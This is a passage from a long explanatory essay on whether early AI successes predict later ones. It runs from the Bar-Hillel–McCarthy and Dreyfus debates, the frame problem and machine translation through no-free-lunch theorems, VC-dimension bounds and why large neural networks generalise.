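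Despite the jokes, Bar-Hillel and Selfridge seriously disagreed about what would count as success. Bar-Hillel considered a false premise a defect even if the machine happened to reach a sensible conclusion, because a machine that consistently reasoned from false premises would sooner or later go wrong. Selfridge thought that any system that coped with the world would contain some falsehoods, and that it should be judged by its performance. Most later work on machine learning has used Selfridge's test. People judge a network by its results on held-back cases and rarely ask whether each internal step is valid.

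### Whether a small example contains the large problem

McCarthy accepted that his model would have to become more complex to deal with practical problems. He said they still disagreed because he believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example, and that solving them there would make it easy to increase the complexity. Bar-Hillel had few objections to the general programme, but he thought that a sound version of even this one argument would be many orders of magnitude more complex. He was not persuaded that McCarthy had taken the first step.

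McCarthy and Bar-Hillel were debating whether a method that handles a simplified problem will also handle the full one. They were not discussing transfer of training in today's sense, since the advice taker was not going to practise one task and then attempt another, and no one proposed to measure whether learning about airports helped it with anything else.

McCarthy wanted the advice taker to use one store of knowledge for problems that nobody had in mind when they supplied the facts. Transfer requires something similar, because a system must select the parts of its experience in one area that are relevant to another and ignore the rest. Thorndike and Woodworth's subject W. had learned something about judging short lines, and it seems to have misled him when he judged long ones. A learner that cannot tell which of its knowledge is relevant may get no transfer, or negative transfer, however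 much it knows.

### The frame problem and later verdicts

Researchers found deep difficulties in the airport example, some of which Bar-Hillel had not mentioned. The best known is the frame problem, which is how to represent what stays the same when something happens. Lifschitz and colleagues explain it with McCarthy's premises. The plan assumes that the car will still be at home after the person has walked to it, but the premises don't include this, so the machine can't rule out that walking moved the car somewhere else.

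One remedy is to write down everything that each action leaves unchanged, but with many actions and facts this takes an enormous number of statements. People seem instead to assume by default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic cannot express such a default directly, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default conclusion must be withdrawn when new information contradicts it, such as the news that somebody has borrowed the car. Researchers developed several logics that allow this, called nonmonotonic logics, largely to deal with the frame problem.

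Side effects need care even with a default. When someone drives to the airport, they are no longer at home but are still in the county, and the car has moved too. McCarthy's rule about going recorded only that the person arrives. Lifschitz and colleagues wrote a fuller description that covered all of this. They also specified that a person cannot walk and drive at the same time, and that a car does not fit into the space around a desk. They gave a planning program the description, the starting situation and the goal, and allowed it two steps. The program found McCarthy's solution in 0.08 seconds.

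The result supports part of each man's position. The small example did contain conceptual difficulties worth studying, as McCarthy had claimed, and a solution to the frame problem is useful for much more than planning a trip to the airport. But researchers took about forty years to give a satisfactory account of a problem with two steps and a handful of objects, and some of the ideas they needed were only a few years old. That is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's expectation that greater complexity would come easily. Lifschitz and colleagues also chose the relevant facts by hand, and wrote that AI researchers had about as little to say about how to choose premises as they had in 1959.

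Cobb mentions Rebecca Skinner's argument that Bar-Hillel's remark about dividing up the facts in the universe was the first statement of the frame problem. Whether it was depends on how broadly one uses the term. In the narrow sense, the frame problem concerns which facts remain true after an action, whereas Bar-Hillel asked which facts a machine should consider in the first place. The two are related, since a machine that updates its knowledge after an action should ideally check only the facts that the action could have affected. They are still worth distinguishing, because in forty years of work on the airport example, researchers made great progress on the narrow problem and very little on Bar-Hillel's.

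Others have sided more generally with Bar-Hillel. Cobb quotes the computer scientist Michael Genesereth as saying that perhaps Bar-Hillel was right, and Elliott Macklovitch that he was almost entirely right. Genesereth's opinion carries some weight because he was sympathetic to the proposal. In *McCarthy's idea* (1996), he describes the advice taker as central to AI and as the basis for technologies such as logic programming, though he adds that none of them is true to the ideal.

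### McCarthy's later view

McCarthy kept working on the problem and came to describe its difficulty in terms that Bar-Hillel might have accepted. In *The travel problem in FOL and Prolog* (1983), written twenty-five years after Teddington as notes for a fuller account of planning a trip, he was still deciding what a realistic version of the example should contain. He noted that the small example had left out changing situations, the need to get information as part of travelling, and obstacles along the way. An experienced traveller also postpones every decision that can wait, so the machine should be able to prove that the only thing to do immediately is to book the flight.

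By 1984, companies were using expert systems, programs that contain a specialist's knowledge of one field, such as the diagnosis of infections. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that these programs often performed very impressively within their fields. But he called them brittle, meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned. A medical program might contain many facts about bacteria but lack the facts that patients exist before they fall ill and that they can die.

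McCarthy gave his fullest assessment in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1987. He had chosen that title for his 1971 Turing Award lecture but had been unable to write up his thoughts satisfactorily at the time. He now wrote that the problem of generality was almost as unsolved as ever. One symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with how it stored its data. Another was that nobody knew how to build a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

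In the same essay, McCarthy returned to the kind of objection that Bar-Hillel had made about "at". If someone writes an axiom about what it means for a book to be *on* a table, a critic can ask what may lie between the two, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before the word applies. McCarthy argued that a critic with some ingenuity can nearly always find a wider context in which an axiom fails. He suggested that machines should represent the context in which an axiom holds and be able to move to a broader one when necessary, rather than that people should look for axioms that hold everywhere. This is better than his 1958 answer, but it depends heavily on relevance, because the machine has to detect when it has left the context in which its axioms are true.

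McCarthy's later essay *From Here to Human-Level AI* distinguishes a bounded situation, in which the designer has decided in advance what information the program must take into account, from the common-sense situation, in which almost anything might matter. Checkers is bounded because nothing outside the board affects the best move, so success at it gives little evidence about how a program would choose among facts in a setting without such limits. McCarthy also complained in the essay that people had redefined AI in ways that left the difficult part to humans.

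### Everyday reasoning in language models

Language models have changed the dispute because they acquire everyday knowledge in pretraining, without anyone writing it down as premises or filing it under headings. They also learn what people usually mention when they discuss a subject. Asked in ordinary English how to get from a desk at home to an airport, a current model can mention taxis, traffic and the departure time, which Bar-Hillel accused McCarthy of leaving out. The logical approach did not achieve this kind of success in forty years. But advice about getting to airports is very common in written text, so the question is a very easy test of whether a model can identify what matters.

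Language models still seem to have difficulty with planning. Katz (2026) reports that they do not perform well on it and describes increasing efforts to tackle it with tools built around the models. This is a general assessment by planning specialists, not a measurement of everyday reasoning. Katz also describes planning as making a sequence of decisions when information about the task and the environment is available, which in McCarthy's terms is the stage after somebody has collected the premises. A model could plan badly, perhaps because it loses track of a long series of steps, and still be good at identifying which facts matter to an ordinary problem. It could also solve every planning puzzle without this ability, because the puzzles state all the relevant facts and no others.

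A test of Bar-Hillel's question would have to let the model decide which facts are relevant. The user might mention early in a long conversation that their car's battery is dead, spend an hour on other subjects, and then ask for the quickest way to the airport. The model should connect the battery with the journey, although nothing in the question points to it, and leave out the rest of the conversation. The experimenter would also need to vary the decisive fact, perhaps to a marathon or an expired driving licence, so that the model couldn't succeed just by learning to ask about batteries.

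## Whether early success predicts later success

McCarthy expected that once somebody had solved the difficulties in a small example, the larger problem would be fairly easy to solve. Bar-Hillel had watched researchers in machine translation form the same expectation. In October and November 1958, shortly before the Teddington symposium, he visited nearly all the major American groups in the field. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, recalls that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the work occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost three million dollars a year.

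Many machine translation researchers were aiming at fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation as good as a qualified person's with no human editing. Early programs turned Russian, German and French texts into something that an expert reader could often make sense of, and many researchers felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard.

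Bar-Hillel used a calculation to show how counting solved problems can mislead. In a Russian sentence of twenty words, some words have only one possible English rendering and others have several, so there may be a few tens of thousands of ways to translate the sentence word by word. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain, and the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities. But a fifth of the words are still undecided, and a wrong choice for any of them could spoil the sentence. Bar-Hillel thought that the methods of the time left at least five or six words undecided.

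### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel grew more pessimistic over the decade. Bar-Hillel (1953) held that machine translation would, for the present, need a human editor to be accurate. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. By 1960 he believed he could almost prove that it was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

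Bar-Hillel's proof is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the 1960 survey. In its very short story, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The box is in the pen, and John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader chooses the enclosure at once, but he claims that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

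Readers manage it, he explained, because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. No dictionary contained this information, and a longer stretch of text would not necessarily provide it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it was also true for machines. A program that took "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen."

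Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

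The chairs are a poor example for Bar-Hillel's purpose, since one rule of arithmetic produces all those facts and nobody has to store them. He conceded that a machine might perform the same inferences, but still objected that no one had a serious proposal for making it perform them when a person would. This is the relevance problem he had raised against the advice taker, and it is a better objection than that there are infinitely many facts.

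The pen sentence shows that translation sometimes depends on knowledge of the world, but a single sentence cannot show that a machine's average must fall short of a human's. Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and he said that he was comparing averages only. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. A machine that failed on all of them could still match the human average if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

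He advised keeping a human editor and letting the machine leave doubtful words unresolved. He particularly disliked the idea of printing the most likely translation every time and accepting that about 5% of the text would be wrong. Readers would get smooth text with few clues to where the mistakes were.

### The name of the fallacy

In his demonstration, Bar-Hillel describes the first-step fallacy among optimists about machine translation, but he calls it the "80% fallacy", a term he took from an earlier chapter on translation by William Bull, Charles Africa and Daniel Teichroew. People who have done 80% of the work expect the remaining 20% to take a quarter as much effort. Bar-Hillel thought it would take many times as much, and that a few per cent could never be done.

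The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to popularise the later name, the first-step fallacy. In 2012 he credited it to Bar-Hillel and dated it to about the 1960s. The attribution is plausible, since the idea is clearly in the 1960 survey. But the two names describe slightly different mistakes. Someone who commits the 80% fallacy has done most of the work and underestimates the rest, whereas someone who commits the first-step fallacy may not be on a path to the goal at all.

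### Dreyfus and the predictions of 1957

Dreyfus came to the subject through the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where Newell and Simon had done some of their work. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired him as a consultant to evaluate its AI research, and released his report over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a talk that Simon gave in 1957. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would soon match the range of the human mind. He predicted that within ten years:

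1. a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics considered aesthetically valuable;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

With two years left, Dreyfus found little sign of the first two. He described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In chess, a program at Los Alamos played a weak but legal game on a reduced board in 1956, and a year later another played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon then announced a more elaborate program, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. After his geometry program proved simple theorems in 1959, Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting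 results in number theory three years later, but they were not. In translation, five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars and had mainly learned how complicated language is.

Two researchers had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He wanted researchers to ask whether they were on a continuum, where each advance would be harder than the last but still possible, or whether a gap separated them from the goal.

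Dreyfus believed that early programs could do only part of what a human player does. In one of his examples, a chess player thinking aloud says he notices that an opponent's rook is undefended, and only then begins to work through possible moves. Dreyfus called this working through "counting out", and computers could do it. He argued that the player had not found the rook by counting out, because people consider fewer than a hundred positions when they analyse a move. Instead, a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook. Dreyfus thought that early programs did well at games in which counting out is enough, and failed where a player needs this wider awareness to avoid considering an impossible number of moves. He made similar claims about telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and about tolerating ambiguity in language. He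 thought that only computers of an entirely different sort could have these abilities.

### The argument in steps

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus differ in detail, but one can set out what they have in common as follows.

1. Early programs succeeded on the easy cases of a task.
2. The hard cases require an ability that the easy cases do not.
3. Success on cases that do not require an ability is no evidence that a method can provide it.
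4. So the early successes are no evidence that the same methods will handle the hard cases.
5. No other program for a digital computer could provide the ability either.
6. So digital computers will never handle the hard cases.

Dreyfus criticises Simon's forecast in the first four steps and makes his own in the last two. A reader can agree that Simon's optimism was unjustified and still think that Dreyfus had no good reason to set a permanent limit.

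The history in step 1 is less regular than Dreyfus suggested. He acknowledged that work on pattern recognition had no simple early successes. Samuel's checkers program kept improving until it beat a former Connecticut champion. Newell, Shaw and Simon's theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the 52 theorems they chose from a standard work on logic. Hao Wang's program later proved all 52 in less than five minutes, without the rules of thumb on which the Logic Theorist relied. Dreyfus mentioned this in passing as a point against rules of thumb, but it is also a case of a different method proving theorems that an earlier one had not.

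Most of the disagreement is about step 2, the claim that the hard cases differ in kind. Bar-Hillel supports it directly for translation by identifying the missing knowledge, the sizes of boxes and pens. Dreyfus's evidence about the chess player is weaker. It may show that people find good moves without counting out alternatives, but a machine might find equally good moves in another way. To establish step 2, one has to show what any successful player would need, not only what people use.

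Step 3 is too strong. A method that failed on the easy cases would almost certainly fail on the hard ones, so success removes one reason for doubt. How much it should raise confidence depends on how much the easy and hard cases have in common. Dreyfus's tree is persuasive because everybody knows that trees do not reach the moon. The first aeroplanes also covered only a short distance, but people improved them and eventually crossed oceans. An observer would need to know something about trees or wings to tell which first step led further. The early successes are therefore some evidence, but too weak to support a ten-year deadline.

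### Papert's reply

Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, concentrated on the impossibility claim in steps 5 and 6. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968) is an angry draft, but its main criticism is careful. Papert found three separate claims in Dreyfus's work, namely that computers have limits in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limits lay not far beyond what programs could already do. He thought the first was either too vague to assess or trivially true, in the way that neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square. The claim would matter to researchers only if someone could say where the limits were.

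Papert accused Dreyfus of repeatedly treating the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure would work. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn. Papert also accused him of ignoring the size of the machines, as when he asked whether computers can play chess instead of which computers can play it and how well. Even if the failures of the 1950s and 1960s had shown that the tasks were too much for the computers of the day, Papert wrote, one could still ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

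Papert's answer to the charge of stagnation is less convincing. He was right that Dreyfus had never explained how to measure progress and had relied on old results. He also pointed out that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus, but Dreyfus was an amateur, so his loss was little evidence of how close programs were to winning the world championship. Papert added that a maturing science moves from building whole machines to solving specialised problems, as aviation had done, and that outsiders mistake this change for stagnation. This can happen, but defenders of a stalled field could make the same argument, and Papert gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

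Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* recommends Papert's reply as a guide to present debates, because critics still assume that an unsolved problem can't be solved. The warning is fair, but enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they assume that an improvement will continue. Both groups judge the whole future of a task by one method's recent record.

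### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

A few years later, the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, to help the council decide which research to fund. In his survey *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) reported widespread disappointment and called machine translation the most notorious case. Like Dreyfus, he compared past predictions with results, but he also proposed a general mathematical cause, the combinatorial explosion.

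The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things being combined. Suppose a machine solves a problem by trying every group of five facts from its memory. With 100 facts there are about 75 million groups. With 1,000 facts there are about 8 trillion, so ten times as many facts means roughly 110,000 times as much work. Papert's computer with a thousand times the capacity would be far too slow. This makes step 2 more precise, because a method can work perfectly on a small problem and be useless on a large one of the same type.

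The remedy was to give the program rules of thumb about which combinations to ignore. Lighthill observed that these rules came from people who knew the subject, and that programs succeeded only when their designers put in a great deal of knowledge of one field. The best chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player. He attributed most of that to the people who devised the rules for scoring a position, and the rest to the computer's speed. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed. He therefore concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a highly general system, able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, before the end of the twentieth century.

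McCarthy, Donald Michie and Richard Gregory discussed Lighthill's findings with him in a BBC debate in June 1973, according to a later edition of Lighthill's report (1973). Lighthill had divided AI into automation for particular purposes, computer models of the nervous system, and the building of robots as a bridge between them. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that this left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problems and ways of solving them independently of any application or of how animals do it. If that study succeeded, it might provide general ways to avoid useless combinations, and people would not have to supply new rules for every subject. McCarthy could hardly deny the combinatorial explosion, since he had written in 1958 that the advice taker could not run its deduction routine on everything it knew.

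McCarthy (1986) later accepted much of the critics' history. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, he calls the account by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart approximately correct as far as it goes. He adds that his own programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it, so he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. This is hard to reconcile with his optimism at Teddington. Simon conceded less. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes him in 1995 as saying that computers had already been thinking for 35 years.

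### Chess after 1965

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, thirty years later than Simon had predicted a computer would do it.

Deep Blue was much closer to the early programs than Dreyfus's argument suggests. It searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions by rules its designers had worked out with the help of strong players. Samuel's checkers program did essentially the same. The main differences were decades of refinement and special hardware that examined more than 100 million positions a second. Counting out on that scale was enough to beat the best human player, whatever awareness of the whole board human champions have.

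The combinatorial explosion remained a problem. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that tries them all needs about 35 times the computing power to look one move further ahead, and a million times the power adds only about four moves. Programs can do better by skipping replies that cannot affect the choice, but the growth is still exponential. Lighthill's mathematics therefore explains why progress was slow, but nobody could use it to work out how far ahead a program must look to play better than a champion. Programs were eventually able to look that far.

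For chess, then, even step 4 was misleading, since the early method did extend to the hard cases once people improved it and built much faster machines. Lighthill's point about borrowed human knowledge still applied to Deep Blue, but not to AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

By 2012 Dreyfus was stating the argument more cautiously. He wrote that climbing a hill does not assure anyone that they will reach the sky if they keep going, because they may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. This is hard to dispute as a comment on what early success can prove. But he also said there was no reason to think that researchers were making any progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible, and that does not follow from the first claim. Someone might overlook a serious problem on the right path, as the chess researchers of the 1950s did when they underestimated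 the problem by decades.

### Translation after 1960

Progress with the early translation methods did stall. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1966 concluded that the money spent on machine translation had produced very little of use, and Lighthill saw nothing in the following years to change that conclusion. Josselson (1971) writes that people in the field generally accepted Bar-Hillel's view that fully automatic high-quality translation was exceedingly difficult, if not impossible. That wording does not separate the failure of the existing methods from the claim that no method could succeed. Dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules did not lead to good automatic translation, but it took a different kind of system to show whether other methods could.

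That system learned from examples. From around 1990 researchers built programs that estimated likely translations from large collections of texts in two languages, and neural networks replaced these programs in the 2010s. Language models can now translate as well as do many other tasks. Bar-Hillel had devoted a section of his survey to the overestimation of statistics, and had advised against ever letting a machine choose a word purely because it was the most frequent translation. Learned systems use far more of the context than the word counts he had in mind, but they still rely on regularities in text, so the successful approach was of a kind he distrusted.

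A current language model can translate the story about Little John and choose the playpen, which refutes the claim that no imaginable program could. The translation is weaker evidence that the model uses facts about the size of boxes. The sentence has been famous among linguists for more than sixty years, so the training data probably includes discussions of it, and a model could also pick the playpen from word associations with "toy" and "Little John". A better test changes the physical facts while keeping the vocabulary nearly the same, as Bar-Hillel did with the pen and the inkstand. Similar sentence pairs, called Winograd schemas, became a standard test of everyday reasoning in the 2010s, and by about 2020 language models were answering most of them correctly. Some of that success may also come from word associations or earlier exposure to the test.

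Bar-Hillel accepted that many readers are satisfied with less than high quality, so the fact that millions of people read machine translations without an editor does not show that machines have reached his full standard. Testing that would require comparing machines with average qualified translators on ordinary documents, across many languages and subjects, using judges who check the meaning against the original. Judges who saw only the translation would tend to reward fluency, and a model can produce a fluent sentence that is wrong. Results for French news articles would also be weak evidence of how well machines translate legal contracts in a language with little training text.

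## New examples from the same source, and from a changed one

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can conclude from examples, explains why results on French news articles are weak evidence about performance on legal contracts. Its standard guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the training examples, and even for those cases a learner needs assumptions that the examples cannot supply.

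### Why examples are not enough

Suppose a spam filter can detect only whether a message contains a link and whether its sender is unknown, so it can distinguish four kinds of message. Its training data contains one message with neither feature, which is not spam, and one with both, which is. Four rules fit these examples: a message is spam if it has a link, if its sender is unknown, only if it has both features, or if it has either. The rules disagree about messages with just one feature, and the examples give no reason to prefer any rule over the others.

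Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that every learner that relies on the examples alone is in this position. For any unseen case, half of the possible rules that fit the examples answer yes and half answer no. A learner that treats those rules equally can therefore only look up the answers to cases it has already seen. To go further, it needs an inductive bias, which Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell as defining as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. The bias may exclude some rules completely, as when Samuel's checkers program could only use the terms he had listed, or it may only make the learner prefer some rules to others.

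David Wolpert published a more general result in 1996, one of several called no-free-lunch theorems. The table illustrates this result for the spam filter. Each row is a rule that might be true, each column is a rule the filter might adopt, and each entry is the number of correct answers on the two unseen kinds of message.

| True rule | Filter uses "link" | Filter uses "unknown sender" | Filter uses "both" | Filter uses "either" |
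|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown sender | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every filter gets half the unseen cases right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wolpert proved that the same happens for any number of features and any learning method, if one averages equally over all possible rules. The result also depends on leaving out the cases that appeared in training, a choice that Wolpert (2020) discusses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

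The usual objection to the theorem is that the real world's rules are not drawn uniformly from all possible rules. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million kinds of message, and 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of those rules have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. A rule picked uniformly at random is therefore almost certain to be as patternless as a million coin tosses, and the answers already seen carry no information about the rest. The theorem assumes that experience is useless, so it cannot prove it. Nobody can prove that the world is more orderly than this, but rejecting machine learning for that reason would also mean rejecting everyday inferences from experience, such as the expectation that bread will be nourishing tomorrow.

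The objection leaves intact Mitchell's point that a learner succeeds only where its bias suits the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), add that many standard methods do not have one fixed bias. The user supplies a set of candidate rules for each application, and learning theory gives a precise answer to how well the method does relative to that set.

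### The guarantee for an unchanged source

Suppose someone writes down *H* rules before seeing any data, and a learner then picks one of them after *m* training examples. The examples come independently from a single source. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it will get a new case from the same source wrong. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the true error of the chosen rule exceeds its training error by at most

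√[(ln *H* + ln(2/*d*)) / 2*m*]

The proof is short.

1. For one rule fixed in advance, the training error behaves like the share of heads in *m* tosses of a coin. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from the true error by more than some margin *g* is at most 2e^(−2*mg*²).
2. With *H* rules, the probability that at least one of them differs by more than *g* is at most *H* times as large.
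3. Setting this probability equal to *d* and solving for *g* gives the formula.

The margin holds for all *H* rules at once, so it also holds for whichever rule the learner picks, even though the learner used the data to pick it.

A filter with 20 on-off settings has 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. With 10,000 examples and *d* = 0.05, ln *H* is 13.9 and ln(2/*d*) is 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is about 0.00088, and the square root of that, the margin, is 0.030. If the filter gets 2% of the training messages wrong, one can be 95% confident that it will get no more than about 5% of new ones wrong. Doubling the number of settings to 40 squares the number of rules but raises the margin only from 3 to 4 percentage points.

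This does not contradict Wolpert, because the guarantee limits only the gap between training error and true error. If the true rule were a list of coin tosses, each of the million rules would have a true error of about 50%. The best training error would probably be no lower than 47%, so the user would see that the filter had failed.

Most learners choose among infinitely many rules, since their weights can take any value. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (1971) extended the theory to such cases by measuring how flexible a set of rules is instead of counting its members. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane can split three points that are not in a row into any two groups. Lines cannot do this for any set of four points. In a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite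 corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore three. Leslie Valiant (1984) also required the learner to find a good rule in a reasonable computing time.

The central theorem, as described in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), is that a set of rules has a guarantee of this kind, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The number of adjustable weights is not a reliable substitute for the dimension. Sine curves with frequency as their only adjustable number have an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable frequency can fit arbitrarily many points.

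All of this assumes that training examples and later cases come independently from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call that a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Under that assumption, the theory supports the old statistical advice to keep the set of rules small compared with the amount of data, or at least to penalise a complicated fit.

### Networks that fit random labels

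Large neural networks go against this advice. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can express up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a margin of more than 3,000 percentage points, even though an error rate can't exceed 100%. One could hope that the formula is too pessimistic, because training may reach only a small set of simple rules among those the network can express.

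In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, after replacing the training labels with random ones. With the usual training procedure and settings, the networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but they got 90% of new pictures wrong, as random guessing would. Networks trained on the real labels also fitted them almost perfectly, but did well on new pictures.

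Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if training could reach only a small set of simple rules, networks trained on random labels would have had a high training error. Their error was low, so even the set of rules that training can reach is too flexible for the classical guarantee. Penalties on complicated fits do not explain the networks' success on new pictures either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the standard ones, such as a penalty on large weights, the networks did only slightly worse.

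Suppose the labels are so noisy that no rule can have a true error below 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its true error is at least 10 points, however many examples it gets. No general guarantee of a small gap can therefore cover it. Statisticians had long treated a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would do badly on new cases. But in many experiments, as researchers made a model larger, its error on new cases fell, rose until the model could just fit all the training data, and then fell again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

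None of this refutes the theorems, which give the conditions required for a guarantee that holds for every possible source. A learner without such a guarantee may still do well on the sources people care about. The experiment shows that the classical theory does not explain why large networks do well on them.

A network that fits random labels may still learn something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels can help it learn later from new pictures with real labels, though under other conditions it hurts. The benefit presumably comes from the pictures, which still contain edges, textures and shapes even if their labels are meaningless.

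### Explanations based on simplicity

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that old ideas were already enough to explain all this. Researchers had concentrated on biases that forbid some rules, but a learner can also allow every rule and prefer some of them, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. He illustrates it with a polynomial of very high order, flexible enough to pass through any of the data in his examples, and a penalty that grows for each higher power. The learner chooses a straight line when the data lie on one, because that line fits them with the smallest penalty, but it can still fit noise by accepting a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues' networks behaved in the same way, and Wilson also reproduces their results with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than the current networks.

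A variant of the sample guarantee suits such learners. Before seeing the data, someone gives each rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the true error of any rule then exceeds its training error by no more than

√[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*m*]

If every weight is 1/*H*, this is nearly the earlier formula. The term for *d* is slightly smaller because the new formula limits the gap in one direction only. If the weights differ, a rule with a high weight gets a strong guarantee no matter how many other rules the learner could have chosen. One can base each rule's weight on the length of its description, halving the weight for each extra bit.

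If there are 50,000 training pictures and someone can compress the trained network to 1,000 bits, the margin is about 8 percentage points. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them can almost never have a description much shorter than that. Its margin is about 107 points, which guarantees nothing. The formula can thus distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised noise, which the VC dimension cannot do. These numbers are illustrative, but Wilson cites a real calculation showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The bound is loose, since good networks make far fewer mistakes in practice, but it is well below the 90% error rate of guessing.

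Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise explanations that appeal to the simplicity of an individual rule. They write that the classical theorems connect good generalisation to a simple *set* of rules, and that they know of no comparable theorem for single rules. Calling a trained network "simple" then presents an assumption about the world as a familiar principle of method. The length of a rule's description also depends on the language used, since any rule is short in a language that has a word for it.

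Wilson's formula seems to answer part of this, because it is a theorem and applies to individual rules. But it works for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour absurdly complicated rules. A description language that has a short word for cats gives a good guarantee only if short rules in that language fit real photographs. As evidence that they do, Wilson cites experiments by Goldblum and colleagues in which both neural networks and real-world data tended towards patterns with short descriptions. The theorem can therefore show that a particular trained network is likely to do well, but training on photographs produces such a network partly because of what the photographs are like.

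Researchers also disagree about what makes networks prefer simple rules. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps, finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data perfectly. Wilson thinks the procedure matters less than people suppose. He points to experiments in which other ways of training did nearly as well, including one that drew weights at random until some fitted the data. In his view, simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as a network grows, so almost any search is likely to find one. He says it is still an open question why larger networks have this stronger preference.

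### Learning a rule and its exceptions

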